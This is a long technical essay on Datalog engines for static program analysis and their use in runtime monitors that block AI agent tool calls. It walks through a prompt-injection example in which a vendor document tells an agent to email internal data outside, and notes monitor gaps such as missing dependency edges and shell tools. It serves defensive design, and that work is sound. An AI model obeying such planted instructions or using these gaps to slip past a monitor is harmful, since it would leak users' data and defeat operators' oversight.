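# Datalog engines for program analysis as an engineering precedent for checking agent policies

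## Datalog, program analysis and rules for agents

Datalog is a logic language in which rules derive new facts from given facts until no rule yields anything new. Database researchers developed it in the late 1970s and the 1980s. It has since found steady use in static program analysis, which looks for errors and security holes in code without running it. Doop is an analysis framework made up of Datalog rules that work out which objects the variables in a Java program may refer to. Soufflé is an engine that compiles Datalog rules into fast C++ code. CodeQL, a GitHub product, combines an engine, a language and a library of ready-made queries for finding vulnerabilities.

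An AI agent is a language model that can call tools. It reads a request, uses a tool to fetch a file or send an email, reads the result and decides on the next step. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote security policies for such agents as Datalog rules. They also built a monitor, FORGE, which evaluates the rules before each tool call and blocks the call if the rules forbid it. The agent policies published so far have dozens of rules, while the program analysis framework Doop has thousands. Engineers learned what they know about large sets of Datalog rules from program analysis.

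### Facts, rules and the fixpoint

A fact is a row in a named table. DependsOn(v6, v3) is a row in the table, or relation, DependsOn, and means that event v6 may depend on event v3. The name that rules use for a relation is its predicate. A rule has a head on the left and a body on the right:

```
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
```

The sign in the middle means "if" and the comma means "and". The letters e and f are variables, so for any pair of events, if e depends on f and f is tainted, then e is tainted. The rule is recursive because "tainted" appears on both sides. This lets a single rule follow a chain of influence of any length, while a language without recursion would need a separate rule for each length.

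The input facts of a Datalog program form its extensional database, and the facts derived by its rules form its intensional database. *Datalog for Static Analysis* (Greenman, 2017) treats a program as a mapping from input facts to derived facts. The result is the least fixpoint, the smallest set that contains the input facts and to which no rule can add another fact. The order in which an engine applies the rules does not affect the result.

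Datalog evaluation over a finite set of facts always ends because the rules can derive only finitely many facts. Every variable in the head of a rule must also occur in its body, so a rule can only use existing constants. With *n* constants and *r* derived relations of at most *a* columns each, there are at most *r* · *n*^*a* possible derived facts. Every round of rule application except the last adds at least one of them, so evaluation must eventually stop. For a fixed set of rules, the bound is polynomial in the number of constants.

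The termination argument fails once rules can do arithmetic. The rule `Count(n + 1) :- Count(n).` makes a new constant each time it fires, so it never stops. Soufflé permits such rules, and Scholz notes in the lecture slides *Soufflé* that its arithmetic makes the language Turing-equivalent. Palumbo and colleagues let a policy call outside functions, for instance to process strings or consult a classifier. Termination is still guaranteed if a function only inspects existing values, but not if it builds new strings inside a recursion. A policy author who goes beyond plain Datalog therefore has to check that the particular rule set terminates.

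A rule may also test that a fact is absent. One of the FORGE examples denies a protected call that nobody has approved:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so the engine must finish computing HasApproval before it evaluates this rule. Stratified negation applies this requirement to the whole program, allowing "not" only in front of relations that the engine can compute completely before it evaluates the rule that negates them. The following pair of rules violates this requirement.

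```
Allow(a) :- Action(a), not Deny(a).
Deny(a)  :- Action(a), not Allow(a).
```

Two outcomes are equally consistent with these rules, one with the action allowed and one with it denied. Answer Set Programming, a close relative of Datalog, accepts both rules together and returns both solutions. Stratified Datalog rejects the combination, but every program it accepts has exactly one result, which a monitor needs to give a yes-or-no answer.

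### The running example

Palumbo and colleagues illustrate their approach with an agent that has to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a prompt injection, an instruction planted in data in the hope that the agent will obey it. This one tells the agent to send internal data to an outside address. The run has seven events:

- v0: a system message configures the agent.
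- v1: the user asks for a summary of the vendor document.
- v2: the agent calls `read_file` on that document.
- v3: the file system returns the text, planted instruction included.
- v4: the agent calls `read_file` on a sensitive internal file.
- v5: the file system returns the contents.
- v6: the agent requests `send_email` to an outside recipient.

Such a record of messages, tool calls and tool results is an agent trace. With an edge from each event to the later events it may have influenced, the trace becomes an event graph. Event v6 is a candidate action, which the agent has requested and nobody has yet carried out. The decision lies with a reference monitor, a component outside the agent that must approve each candidate action. The policy is to deny an external send that depends on both untrusted input and secret data, and it takes five rules:

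```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The monitor supplies five input facts:

```
UntrustedInput(v3).   SensitiveInput(v5).   ExternalSend(v6).
DependsOn(v6, v3).    DependsOn(v6, v5).
```

In the first round, only the two non-recursive label rules match, and they derive Tainted(v3) and HasSecret(v5). In the second round, the recursive rules propagate both labels along the edges to the email, deriving Tainted(v6) and HasSecret(v6). All three conditions of the last rule now hold, so it derives Deny(v6) in the third round. The fourth round adds nothing, so the fixpoint has five derived facts. With seven events and three one-column derived relations, the maximum was twenty-one. Because the fixpoint includes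 Deny(v6), the monitor blocks the email.

If the second file were a public price list, SensitiveInput(v5) would be absent, and neither HasSecret(v6) nor Deny(v6) would follow. The monitor would then check for a derived Allow fact and, if there were none, apply the operator's default. If a policy derives both Allow and Deny for one action, Deny takes precedence. A check on the tool name alone could not distinguish this case from the original, because both contain the same call to `send_email`.

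The five input facts leave out some edges. The agent had already read v3 when it issued v4, and v5 is the result of v4, so a full event graph also contains DependsOn(v4, v3) and DependsOn(v5, v4). With these edges, the rules label the internal file itself as tainted, although the vendor wrote none of it. The verdict on v6 stays the same. An edge means only that the earlier event may have influenced the later one. Palumbo and colleagues accept surplus edges, which can only lead this policy to block more. They regard missing edges as the real danger, because the policy is then checked against an incomplete record of what happened.

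### The same rules over a program

Points-to analysis computes which objects each variable in a program may refer to. Most other analyses of languages like Java build on it. Smaragdakis and Bravenboer, in *Using Datalog for Fast and Easy Program Analysis*, give a minimal version in two rules, here in the notation used above:

```
VarPointsTo(h, v)  :- AssignHeapAllocation(h, v).
VarPointsTo(h, to) :- Assign(to, from), VarPointsTo(h, from).
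```

The first rule covers statements such as `a = new A()`, which create an object and store it in a variable. The second covers copies from one variable to another. For the program `a = new A(); b = a; c = b;` the rules derive that all three variables may refer to the same object. These rules have the same form as the two Tainted rules, except that they have an extra column for the object and use an assignment where the agent policy uses a dependency edge.

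Taint analysis is closer still. It tracks whether data from a source, where unsafe or secret data enters, can reach a sink, where that data does harm, without passing a sanitizer that makes it safe on the way. Here is a program that does what the agent did:

```
doc    = readVendorFile();
secret = readInternalFile();
body   = combine(doc, secret);
send(body);
```

The two reads are sources and `send` is the sink. If Assign replaces DependsOn and variables replace events, the label rules put both labels on `body`. The last rule, with the argument of `send` as its sink, then reports the fourth line. Neither example has a sanitizer, such as a redaction step. Adding one would require another condition in the recursive rules to stop the label at that step.

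*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ByteDance's defence against prompt injection, spells out much of this correspondence. It treats a tool call as a function call, the tool's output as the return value, and the model's reasoning as the code inside a function.

| Program analysis | Agent monitoring | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Agent trace | v0 to v6 |
| Variable or expression | Event | v3, the returned document |
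| Assignment | Dependency edge | DependsOn(v6, v3) |
| Function call and return value | Tool call and tool result | v2 and v3 |
| Library function | Tool | `read_file`, `send_email` |
| Library description | Tool description | what `read_file` reads and returns |
| Source | Untrusted or sensitive input | v3, v5 |
| Sink | Candidate action with an outside effect | v6 |
| Alarm | Denial | Deny(v6) |

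In program analysis, a library description specifies how data flows through code that the analysis does not examine. An agent's tools need similar descriptions because the analysis does not examine their code either. In *AgentArmor*, the entry for `git_clone` records that data flows from the repository address to a new local folder, which the trace alone does not show.

The row for assignments is the weakest. Smaragdakis and Bravenboer call the step from a Java program to its input facts purely syntactic. For example, the statement `b = a` gives one Assign fact. No such statement exists inside a language model. FORGE makes every message from the model depend on all the messages in the history that the model received. Wang and colleagues instead ask a second language model which earlier inputs led to an action, which gives fewer edges but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. *PACE* (2026),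 another system that checks tool calls, matches the arguments of each call against a record of known values instead of carrying taint labels through such opaque steps.

Checking an agent trace is simpler than analyzing a program in one respect. The trace already records which tool ran, so checking it doesn't require the mutual recursion that program analysis uses to find out which functions call which. A Java call such as `x.run()` can lead to different methods depending on the object in `x`. The analysis therefore needs points-to facts to find the calls, and it needs the calls to complete the points-to facts. Smaragdakis and Bravenboer see this recursion as the source of all complexity in program analysis.

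### What does not carry over

A static analysis approximates all possible runs, while a monitor observes one actual run. If the program above read the internal file only when an administrator had set a flag, the analysis would still report the flow, since some run could take that path. A trace records whether v4 and v5 actually occurred. It also records each call as a separate event, whereas a static analysis merges many calls of a function unless it is context-sensitive, meaning that it treats different callers separately. But a monitor cannot establish before deployment that no run will break the policy. That requires static analysis, which *AgentFlow* (2026) provides for agents. It builds a dependency graph from the agent program and checks whether data influenced by a prompt can reach the arguments of a privileged tool.

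GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes an analysis that ends with results for code review and triage, so a false alarm takes a reviewer some minutes to deal with. An agent policy check takes effect immediately. A false denial stops acceptable work in the middle of a task, and a missed flow lets the email go out before anyone can look at it. How disruptive a false denial is depends on the system's response. FORGE returns an explanation to the agent, which can try another way, while *AgentArmor* rejects the whole run.

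An agent's tool list and the text it handles are less regular than a programming language. CodeQL rule authors can rely on a fixed database schema for each supported language, with a table for every construct. An agent's operator can add or change a tool at any time, and *PACE* starts a new policy version whenever a tool schema changes. Some tools also have little structure for rules to refer to. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a policy that forbids uploading a file copied from a certain server list and not rewritten since. Rules can refer to the writing and copying steps directly if each has its own tool, but with a general shell tool every event is a command string, and the policy only approximates what it is meant to forbid.

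Free text is even harder to check. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), checks on a trace's structure cannot enforce policies about the meaning of text. A classifier can turn meaning into facts, but those facts are uncertain. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) describe two messages that refer to a confidential company with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. A cut-off of 0.5 classifies both as not referring to the company, so an outside call that depends on both messages is allowed. Yet the probability that at least one refers to the company is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and can be as high as 0.70 if they are not. The paper's method carries the probabilities through the Datalog derivation and compares an upper bound for the whole run with the threshold.

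### From deductive databases to agents

Greenman traces Datalog to a workshop on logic and databases in 1978. By 1989, when Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca surveyed the language in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, its theory and main optimisation methods were in place, but there was no commercial engine. Researchers in program analysis were slow to adopt it. In 1994 Thomas Reps used a Datalog database to find the parts of a program that affect a given point, and reported that it ran about ten times slower than C, or worse.

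In 2004, John Whaley and Monica Lam at Stanford introduced bddbddb, a Datalog engine for points-to analysis. According to Greenman, analyses that distinguished between callers could previously handle Java programs of up to about 3,000 lines. Larger programs typically had about 10^14 distinct call paths. Whaley and Lam stored their relations as binary decision diagrams, which use the repetition among those paths to compress the data, and their analysis finished in minutes. They and their colleagues later wrote taint analyses in Datalog.

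Doop followed in 2009 and put the whole analysis into Datalog, which one specialist had written might be impossible. Earlier systems had left parts of the work, such as the harder kinds of call graph, to ordinary code. Doop ran on a commercial engine from LogicBlox and used plain tables instead of decision diagrams. Doop's creators, Smaragdakis and Bravenboer, report that it ran one common analysis more than 15 times faster than Paddle, the leading system until then, with identical results.

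Semmle, which GitHub bought in 2019, developed QL, now the language of CodeQL. According to GitHub's *About the QL language*, QL has a syntax similar to SQL, semantics based on Datalog, and classes that are predicates underneath. Oracle Labs developed Soufflé and made it open source on 8 March 2016. *Soufflé* (2016) reports a points-to analysis of the OpenJDK 7 library, with 1.4 million variables and 160,000 methods, in under a minute. Scholz, Jordan and colleagues (2016) designed Soufflé assuming that the rules stay the same while the facts change from one program to the next. *Designing a Datalog Engine for Industrial-Grade Static Analysis* (2024) reports that plain Datalog was still too terse for industrial use and that the developers extended the language.

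Palumbo and colleagues believe they were the first to apply Datalog to the security of running agents. The claim is narrow, because access-control systems such as Binder and SecPAL had long used Datalog to decide who may do what, and *AgentArmor* had applied program analysis to agent traces a year earlier, using a type system instead of Datalog rules. Solko-Breslin and colleagues soon followed, adding probabilities in June 2026, and in July *ToolGuardian* (2026) used Answer Set Programming to deny, for example, any tool that combines shell execution with network access. FORGE itself evaluates its policies with Soufflé, an engine built for static program analysis.

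## How rules are evaluated and compiled

An engine can reach the fixpoint of a rule set in several ways, some of which need much more computation than others. The simplest, naive evaluation, applies every rule to all the known facts, adds the results and repeats until a round adds nothing new. This wastes work, because a rule that matched in one round matches again in every later round. Semi-naive evaluation, which Bancilhon described in 1986, avoids most of this repetition. *Making Formulog Fast* (2024) describes a method for building fast engines that goes back to Soufflé. The method compiles the Datalog program into ordinary code that performs semi-naive evaluation for that one program, and links in optimised data structures.

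### Semi-naive evaluation

Take a chain of five events, w1 to w5, in which each event depends on the one before it and only w1 is tainted at the start. The recursive rule from the email example spreads the label:

```
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
```

A derivation here means one match of the rule's conditions, whether or not the resulting fact is new. The first round of naive evaluation has one match, which adds Tainted(w2). The second repeats that match and has a new one, which adds Tainted(w3). Each round continues this way, so the fourth has four matches and adds Tainted(w5). The fifth repeats those four and adds no facts, so evaluation ends after 14 derivations.

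Semi-naive evaluation relies on a simple observation. If a fact appears for the first time in this round, at least one of the facts behind it must have been new in the round before, since otherwise the engine would have derived it earlier. The engine therefore keeps three relations for each recursive predicate. The full relation holds everything known so far, the delta relation holds what the last round added, and the new relation collects the results of the current round. For the rule above, the algorithm runs as follows:

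1. Put the starting facts into both Tainted and delta.
2. Match the rule with delta in place of Tainted, and put each result that Tainted does not yet contain into new.
3. If new is empty, stop.
4. Otherwise add new to Tainted, let new become the next delta, and return to step 2 with an empty new relation.

| Round | Delta at the start | Naive derivations | Semi-naive derivations | Fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
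| 1 | w1 | 1 | 1 | Tainted(w2) |
| 2 | w2 | 2 | 1 | Tainted(w3) |
| 3 | w3 | 3 | 1 | Tainted(w4) |
| 4 | w4 | 4 | 1 | Tainted(w5) |
| 5 | w5 | 4 | 0 | none |
| Total | | 14 | 4 | |

For a chain of *n* events, naive evaluation makes (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2 derivations and semi-naive evaluation makes *n* − 1. For 1,000 events, that is 500,499 derivations compared with 999.

Some rules have more than one recursive condition. Abeysinghe, Xhebraj and Rompf, in *Flan* (2024), give a points-to rule for statements that read through a pointer, `y := *x`:

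```
pointsTo(y, w) :- load(y, x), pointsTo(x, z), pointsTo(z, w).
```

A new fact can match either of the two pointsTo conditions, so the engine runs two versions of the rule. One version looks up the first condition in the delta and the second in the full relation. The other looks up the first condition in the old relation (the full relation without the delta) and the second in the delta. If this version used the full relation instead of the old one, the engine would process each pair of new facts twice.

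How much semi-naive evaluation saves depends on the shape of the event graph. If each of the five events depends on all the earlier ones, the graph has ten edges, and the first round taints w2 to w5 with four matches. In the second round, naive evaluation matches all ten edges, finds nothing new and stops, again after 14 derivations. Semi-naive evaluation makes 10, because in the second round it follows only the six edges that lead out of newly tainted events. With 1,000 events, naive evaluation makes 500,499 derivations and semi-naive makes 499,500, so the saving almost disappears. FORGE's graphs, which link each model message to its whole history, probably look more like this example than like the chain. On such graphs, the amount of work depends on the number of edges, whichever method the engine uses.

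### Specialising the evaluator to the rules

A general-purpose evaluator has to consult the rules while it runs. In every round, it looks up which relations each rule's conditions name and which columns have to match. These lookups give the same results as long as the rules stay the same, so a compiler can do them in advance.

Abeysinghe and colleagues illustrate this kind of specialisation with a recursive function `power(b, n)` that raises *b* to the power *n*. If *n* is always 5, a specialiser can carry out the recursion beforehand and leave only the expression `b * b * b * b * b`, which is correct for every *b* and needs no tests or recursive calls.

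Soufflé does the same with its evaluator. An interpreter takes two inputs, a program and the data for that program. Specialising the interpreter to one fixed program leaves a new program that needs only the data. Computer scientists call this the first Futamura projection. In Soufflé, the interpreter is the semi-naive evaluator, the fixed program is the set of rules, and the data are the input facts:

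```
result = Evaluate(rules, facts)
       = Specialise(Evaluate, rules)(facts)
```

*Soufflé* describes three specialisations in a row. The first turns the rules into a relational algebra program, a sequence of loops, searches and insertions on whole relations. Take the taint rule again, now with a sanitizer:

```
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f), not Sanitized(e).
```

If Tainted already holds the untrusted inputs, the specialised program looks roughly like this:

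```
delta := Tainted
while delta is not empty:
    new := {}
    for each f in delta:
        for each (e, g) in DependsOn:
            if g = f and e not in Sanitized and e not in Tainted:
                add e to new
    Tainted := Tainted + new
    delta := new
```

The compiled program is a loop that can do only this one job, with no general rule evaluator left in it. Stratification guarantees that Sanitized is complete before the loop starts. The example in *Soufflé* has the same form. It follows the control flow of a Java-like method from its entry and stops at any statement that calls `protect()`. Any call to `vulnerable()` that it reaches violates the policy. In the example method, the call to `protect()` is inside a while loop that may run zero times, so the analysis reports the violation.

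The second specialisation improves the loops. As written above, the inner loop reads every edge for every tainted event, so for the chain of five events it reads 20 edges to find four matches. With *n* events and *m* edges, it reads on the order of *n* · *m* edges in the worst case. Soufflé replaces the scan with a search in an index, a sorted copy of the relation that returns only the edges leading out of f. Each event enters the delta at most once, so the loop now reads each edge at most once. A typical analysis may need hundreds of indexes, and Soufflé computes a minimal set of them.

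The third takes place in the C++ compiler. Soufflé writes the program out as C++ with templates, which are patterns whose parameters the compiler fills in. A relation's parameters fix the kind of data structure, the number and types of the columns, and the order in which to compare them. The taint loop searches DependsOn by its second column, so it needs a B-tree, a sorted search structure, that compares the second column first and the first column only on a tie. Comparing two rows is one of the most frequent operations in the run. Because the column order is fixed, the compiler can reduce each comparison of rows to a couple of direct number comparisons, with no loop over columns or function call.

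The final product is an executable that reads input facts and computes derived facts, holding everything in memory. According to its documentation, Soufflé outperforms ordinary relational databases partly because it has no persistent storage.

### What the benchmarks measure

The engine's developers wanted the speed of hand-written code without the work of writing it. *On fast large-scale program analysis in Datalog* (Subotic, Scholz and colleagues, 2016) lists efficient hand-written code in a language such as C++ among the things that make analysis tools costly to develop. Earlier Datalog engines avoided that work but ran slowly. µZ, the Datalog engine in the Z3 solver, took 340 seconds and 1,667 MB of memory to run a two-rule program that finds all paths in a graph. Scholz and colleagues blamed such results on general evaluation algorithms and on engines designed for database applications.

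The main comparison in *Soufflé* uses the OpenJDK 7 library, which has 350,000 objects and 590,000 method calls. The developers ported three analyses to each engine's Datalog dialect, typically in a few thousand lines per version. They ran the analyses on a server with an eight-core Intel Xeon E5-2690 v2 processor at 3.0 GHz and stopped any run that reached 18 hours.

| Engine | Points-to, context-insensitive | Points-to, context-sensitive | Composite security analysis |
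|---|---|---|---|
| Soufflé | 35 s, 8.5 GB | 6 h 44 min, 206.4 GB | 14 h 45 min, 75.3 GB |
| bddbddb | 30 min, 5.7 GB | did not finish | did not finish |
| SQLite-based engine | 6 h 20 min, 40.2 GB | did not finish | did not finish |
| µZ | did not finish | did not finish | did not finish |

Soufflé ran the context-insensitive analysis in 35 seconds, about 50 times faster than bddbddb and comparable to a hand-written tool that reportedly needs less than a minute. That analysis is very simple and does not compute the call graph as it runs. The other two analyses are closer to what a security team would run, and only Soufflé finished them.

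These figures compare whole engines. Soufflé ran in parallel on eight cores, bddbddb stores its relations as decision diagrams, and SQLite is a general database, so the table does not isolate the effect of compiling the rules. Parallelism alone accounts for a noticeable share of the difference in some cases. *Porting Doop to Soufflé* (2017) reports that Doop ran up to four times faster with shared-memory parallelism than on a single thread. A better test of compilation runs the same rules in the same engine with and without compiling them.

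### Compiler against interpreter

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *An Efficient Interpreter for Datalog by De-specializing Relations*, with a new interpreter for Soufflé. They wanted an interpreter because some cloud environments, such as Amazon's Lambda service, cannot run a C++ compiler, and because a developer who is debugging a rule does not want to recompile after every small change. The interpreter and the compiler share the same parser and relational algebra program. They differ only in the last phase, where the interpreter walks through the program as a tree and carries out each operation directly.

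The data structures were the difficult part because Soufflé's templates allow too many combinations of structure, column types and column orders to compile them all in advance. Hu and colleagues reduced the number by having the interpreter store every value as an integer and always compare columns from left to right. If a search needs another column order, the interpreter rearranges each row before storing it. For the taint loop, it would store DependsOn(w2, w1) as (w1, w2). This leaves a handful of structures with up to 16 columns each, few enough to compile in advance and ship inside the interpreter.

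The measurements used three real workloads, with each benchmark run five times on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon Gold 6130. The slowdown in the table is the interpreter's running time divided by the compiled code's, excluding compile time. The first-run ratio includes compile time, and a value above 1 means the interpreter finishes before the compiler route has produced its first result.

| Workload | Slowdown of the interpreter | First-run ratio, average | First-run ratio, range |
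|---|---|---|---|
| Doop, points-to analysis of Java programs | 1.59 to 2.2 | 2.12 | 1.63 to 2.54 |
| VPC, reachability in Amazon cloud networks | 1.41 to 1.76 | 0.79 | 0.62 to 1.30 |
| DDisasm, recovery of assembly code from binaries | 1.32 to 5.67 | 15.2 | 0.44 to 42.0 |

The network analysis took about two minutes to compile. The interpreter took up to 35 minutes on the largest inputs, so compiling saved time even on the first run. For Doop, the interpreter was faster on every first run once compile time was included.

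An older Soufflé interpreter worked out the column order at run time. It was about ten times slower than compiled code on the two network benchmarks it finished within two hours, up to 12 times slower on Doop, and 43 times slower on `gcc`, the hardest of the disassembly benchmarks. The new interpreter is 5.67 times slower than compiled code on `gcc`. Hu and colleagues say the main difference between the two interpreters is how they compare rows. Soufflé can therefore keep much of the speed it gains from specialisation without compiling the rules, as long as the engine has fast data structures ready for the relations.

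A small number of rules cause the rest of the gap. In one disassembly benchmark, four rules out of more than a hundred caused nearly 73 per cent of it. The worst ran its inner loop 544 million times, and on each pass the interpreter took 14 steps to evaluate one arithmetic condition. When the researchers replaced those steps with a single hand-written instruction, the rule's running time fell from 44 seconds to 4. Rules that mostly look up labels and follow edges, like the five in the email example, do little such arithmetic. An interpreter should handle them comparatively well, although nobody has measured this in the same way for agent policies.

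The `specrand` benchmark falls outside the ranges in the table, but it is the closest to an agent check. On its very small input, the interpreter took 0.46 seconds and the compiled program 0.02 seconds, a ratio of 23. Nearly all of the difference was the time the interpreter needed to build its tree. An agent monitor evaluates a few dozen rules over a short trace, so this kind of setup can easily take longer than the evaluation itself. A monitor that starts a new interpreter for every tool call repeats the setup each time, while one that keeps the tree in memory repeats it only when the rules change.

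### Rules inside a general-purpose language

Soufflé's compiler produces a separate program. A developer who needs something that Soufflé's dialect lacks has to write it in another language and pass data between the two programs in a common format. Abeysinghe and colleagues consider this an obstacle because most analyses are parts of larger systems. Flix, a language with Datalog built in, avoids this separation but generates no specialised code and runs much more slowly.

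The Flan compiler embeds Datalog in the programming language Scala. It is written like a simple Datalog interpreter, but with types that mark whether each value is known when the compiler runs or only when the generated code runs. A Scala library executes the parts that depend only on known values, such as the rules, and generates code for the rest. This applies the method of the `power` example to an entire engine. A rule can call ordinary Scala functions, and Scala's type checker catches basic mistakes in the rules.

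Flan's developers say it also specialises more finely than Soufflé. Soufflé assembles its C++ from text templates, one for each operation, such as a search or an insertion. The index structures stay intact in the generated code, which makes them harder for the C++ compiler to optimise. Flan can reduce an index to plain array operations, and in the developers' experiments such an index could be ten times faster than a generic library index. They tested Flan against Soufflé, Crepe, Ascent and Flix on a simple points-to analysis, a full Doop analysis of several Java programs and an analysis that uses lattices, a kind of ordered value that plain Datalog lacks. They report speedups of 1.4 to 12.5 times, but that range covers several engines, including Flix, which is known to be slow, so it doesn't show how much faster Flan is than Soufflé alone.

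An embedded engine suits agent policies well because they need outside functions, such as string processing and classifiers, more often than points-to rules do, and because the monitor is itself part of a larger program. *Making Formulog Fast* names Ascent, which uses macros to compile Datalog rules inside a Rust program, as another engine that follows Soufflé's approach. It also points out that any new variant of Datalog must close a large gap between research prototype and fast engine before it can handle industrial-size problems. The probabilistic policies of Solko-Breslin and colleagues are such a variant, but their traces are tiny by program-analysis standards, so they may not need to close that gap. Changing a rule in an embedded engine such as Flan or Ascent still requires generating and compiling new code.

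### CodeQL's stored database

CodeQL, by contrast, is designed for queries that change while the facts stay fixed. An extractor turns a codebase into a database that describes the program at one point in time. Users may run hundreds of queries against the same database, and an analyst may write a new one in the middle of an investigation.

*QL* (Avgustinov, de Moor and colleagues, 2016) describes a compiler that first translates each query from QL into plain Datalog. A declared type becomes a condition that the value must satisfy. An expression such as `e = seq.getOperand(i)`, which looks like a method call, becomes a search in a four-column table of expressions for a row that contains `e`, `seq` and `i` in the right places. An optimiser then turns the Datalog into a query plan, which a relational database executes. The person writing the query doesn't see the plan or the database.

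The Datalog stage also allows checks before anything runs. CodeQL's *QL language specification* requires every implementation to detect invalid programs and refuse to evaluate them. Semmle's compiler also infers types for the generated Datalog to find conditions that no value can satisfy, and reports them to the author as likely mistakes. It cannot find all of them, because the general problem is undecidable, but Avgustinov and colleagues found the check effective in practice. A similar check would be valuable for agent policies, where such a mistake is more serious than in a query. A denial rule that can never match, perhaps because two of its conditions exclude each other, leaves an action unprotected without anyone noticing.

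A stored snapshot suits audits of past runs, where the facts are complete and the questions are new, as in a security review of a codebase. After an incident, for example, an operator may want to know which of last month's runs sent data from a certain folder to an outside address. A snapshot is the wrong model for blocking actions in real time, because each tool call adds facts and the monitor must return a result before the call goes ahead.

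### When compiling pays for an agent policy

A live monitor usually resembles the case for which Soufflé's developers designed their engine. An organisation might revise its policy once a week, while the facts change with every event. This pattern favours specialisation, but compilation has to earn back its own cost. Let *C* be the time to compile the rules, *t*ᵢ the time for one decision with the interpreter and *t*c the time with compiled code. Compilation breaks even after

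*N* = *C* / (*t*ᵢ − *t*c)

decisions. In program analysis, one "decision" is a complete run over a codebase, and *N* is small. Hu and colleagues' averages for Doop, a slowdown of about 1.8 and a first-run ratio of 2.12, put the break-even at roughly three and a half runs. A single agent decision is far shorter than a Doop run, so *N* is much larger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy takes 60 seconds to compile and that each decision takes 10 milliseconds with the interpreter and 4 milliseconds with compiled code. Compiling saves 6 milliseconds per decision, so *N*, the number of decisions needed to make up the compile time, is 60 / 0.006 = 10,000. A service that makes one decision per second reaches that number in under three hours, well before a weekly policy update. For a policy written for a single task with 40 tool calls, compiling would take a minute and save about a quarter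 of a second.

The formula counts only computing time. While a new policy compiles, the agent either stands idle or runs under the old rules, and after an attack is discovered, even one minute under the old rules may be too long. Soufflé's interpreter and compiler start from the same rules and the same relational algebra program, so a monitor could enforce an urgent rule with the interpreter at once, compile it in the background and switch to the executable when it is ready. If the language model takes several seconds to produce each request, users will not notice a saving of 6 milliseconds, and an operator with few agents may reasonably never compile.

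Many apparent rule changes can also become changes of fact. Suppose that each task comes with its own list of permitted tools. Instead of generating new rules for each task, the operator can keep one general rule:

```
Deny(a) :- Uses(a, t), not Permitted(t).
```

The monitor then loads the Permitted facts when the task starts, and the compiled program stays the same. Banning a tool in an emergency removes one fact and also leaves the program unchanged. A policy needs new code only if it combines conditions in a way no existing rule covers.

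## Join orders, indexes and slow rules

Compiled code is still slow if it looks up the conditions of a rule in a bad order. This join order changes the cost of a rule and leaves its result the same. Take a session of 2,000 events in which each event depends on all the earlier ones. DependsOn then holds 2,000 · 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs. The two lines below are the same rule, which denies an action that depends on a sensitive input:

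```
Deny(a) :- Candidate(a), DependsOn(a, f), SensitiveInput(f).
Deny(a) :- DependsOn(a, f), SensitiveInput(f), Candidate(a).
```

Suppose the engine evaluates the rule from left to right and the last event is the only candidate action. If Candidate comes first, the engine looks up the 1,999 pairs that begin with that action and checks each one for a sensitive input. If DependsOn comes first, it reads all 1,999,000 pairs, a thousand times as many, to reach the same verdict. The first order also needs an index on the first column of DependsOn, because otherwise the engine would have to scan the whole relation to find the 1,999 pairs.

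A third order can take even less work. If the session has only three sensitive inputs, the engine can pair the candidate with each one and check whether DependsOn contains the pair, which takes three lookups. If most events were sensitive, this order would save almost nothing, so the best choice depends on the data as well as the rule.

*Building a Join Optimizer for Soufflé* (Arch, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect of swapping the first two conditions of a rule from the disassembler DDisasm. On one program, the rule took 120.9 seconds in one order and 0.02 seconds in the other, a factor of over 6,000. The rule looks for a data byte at an address that is the sum of two columns in another relation. In the slow order, the engine goes through 1.5 million data bytes and compares each with an average of 567 recently derived rows, because it cannot look up a row by a sum it has not yet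 computed. In the fast order, it starts from the recent rows, adds the two numbers and looks up the address. The rule derives only 53 facts in either order, so its output doesn't show the wasted work.

### Doop's hand-made indexes

The LogicBlox engine under the original Doop chose join orders by itself but left the indexes to the programmer. Doop's developers arranged them around semi-naive evaluation, which starts each round from the newest facts. A new fact should lead directly to the rows it can combine with. Smaragdakis, in *Declarative Static Program Analysis*, uses the rule for copying a variable as an example:

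```
VarPointsTo(h, to) :- Assign(to, from), VarPointsTo(h, from).
```

A new VarPointsTo fact supplies a value for `from`, so the engine needs an index that finds Assign rows by `from`. With an index only on `to`, it would have to scan every assignment in the program in each round.

Rules with two recursive conditions are harder. The statement `to = base.fld` reads a field of an object, and its rule needs to know both which object `base` refers to and what that object's field contains:

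```
VarPointsTo(h, to) :- Load(to, base, fld), VarPointsTo(b, base),
                      FieldPointsTo(h, b, fld).
```

Either recursive condition can supply the new fact. If the engine has just learned that `base` may refer to object b, it can find the matching Load rows by `base` and then the field contents by b and `fld`. If it has just learned that the field of b may contain h, it must find all variables that refer to b. That search needs VarPointsTo sorted by object, while the copy rule's authors may want it sorted by variable for other searches. LogicBlox allowed one index per relation, as Shiri and Evan (2010), in *Strictly Declarative Specification of Sophisticated Points-to Analysis*, explain, so a second index meant a second relation. An intermediate relation solves the problem:

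```
LoadHeap(to, b, fld) :- Load(to, base, fld), VarPointsTo(b, base).
VarPointsTo(h, to)   :- LoadHeap(to, b, fld), FieldPointsTo(h, b, fld).
```

For each new field fact, the engine can now look up the LoadHeap rows with the same b and `fld` directly, and each relation in these two rules needs only one index. Storing LoadHeap takes extra memory. Doop's rules contain a similar relation called LoadHeapInstanceField, with further columns for context.

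According to Smaragdakis and Bravenboer, analyses without such optimisation typically ran more than 1,000 times slower. The developers also compared the tuned rules with the older framework Paddle on the DaCapo benchmarks, a collection of open-source Java programs. Smaragdakis gives these speedups for analyses with fully equivalent results:

| What the analysis keeps apart | Doop's speedup over Paddle |
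|---|---|
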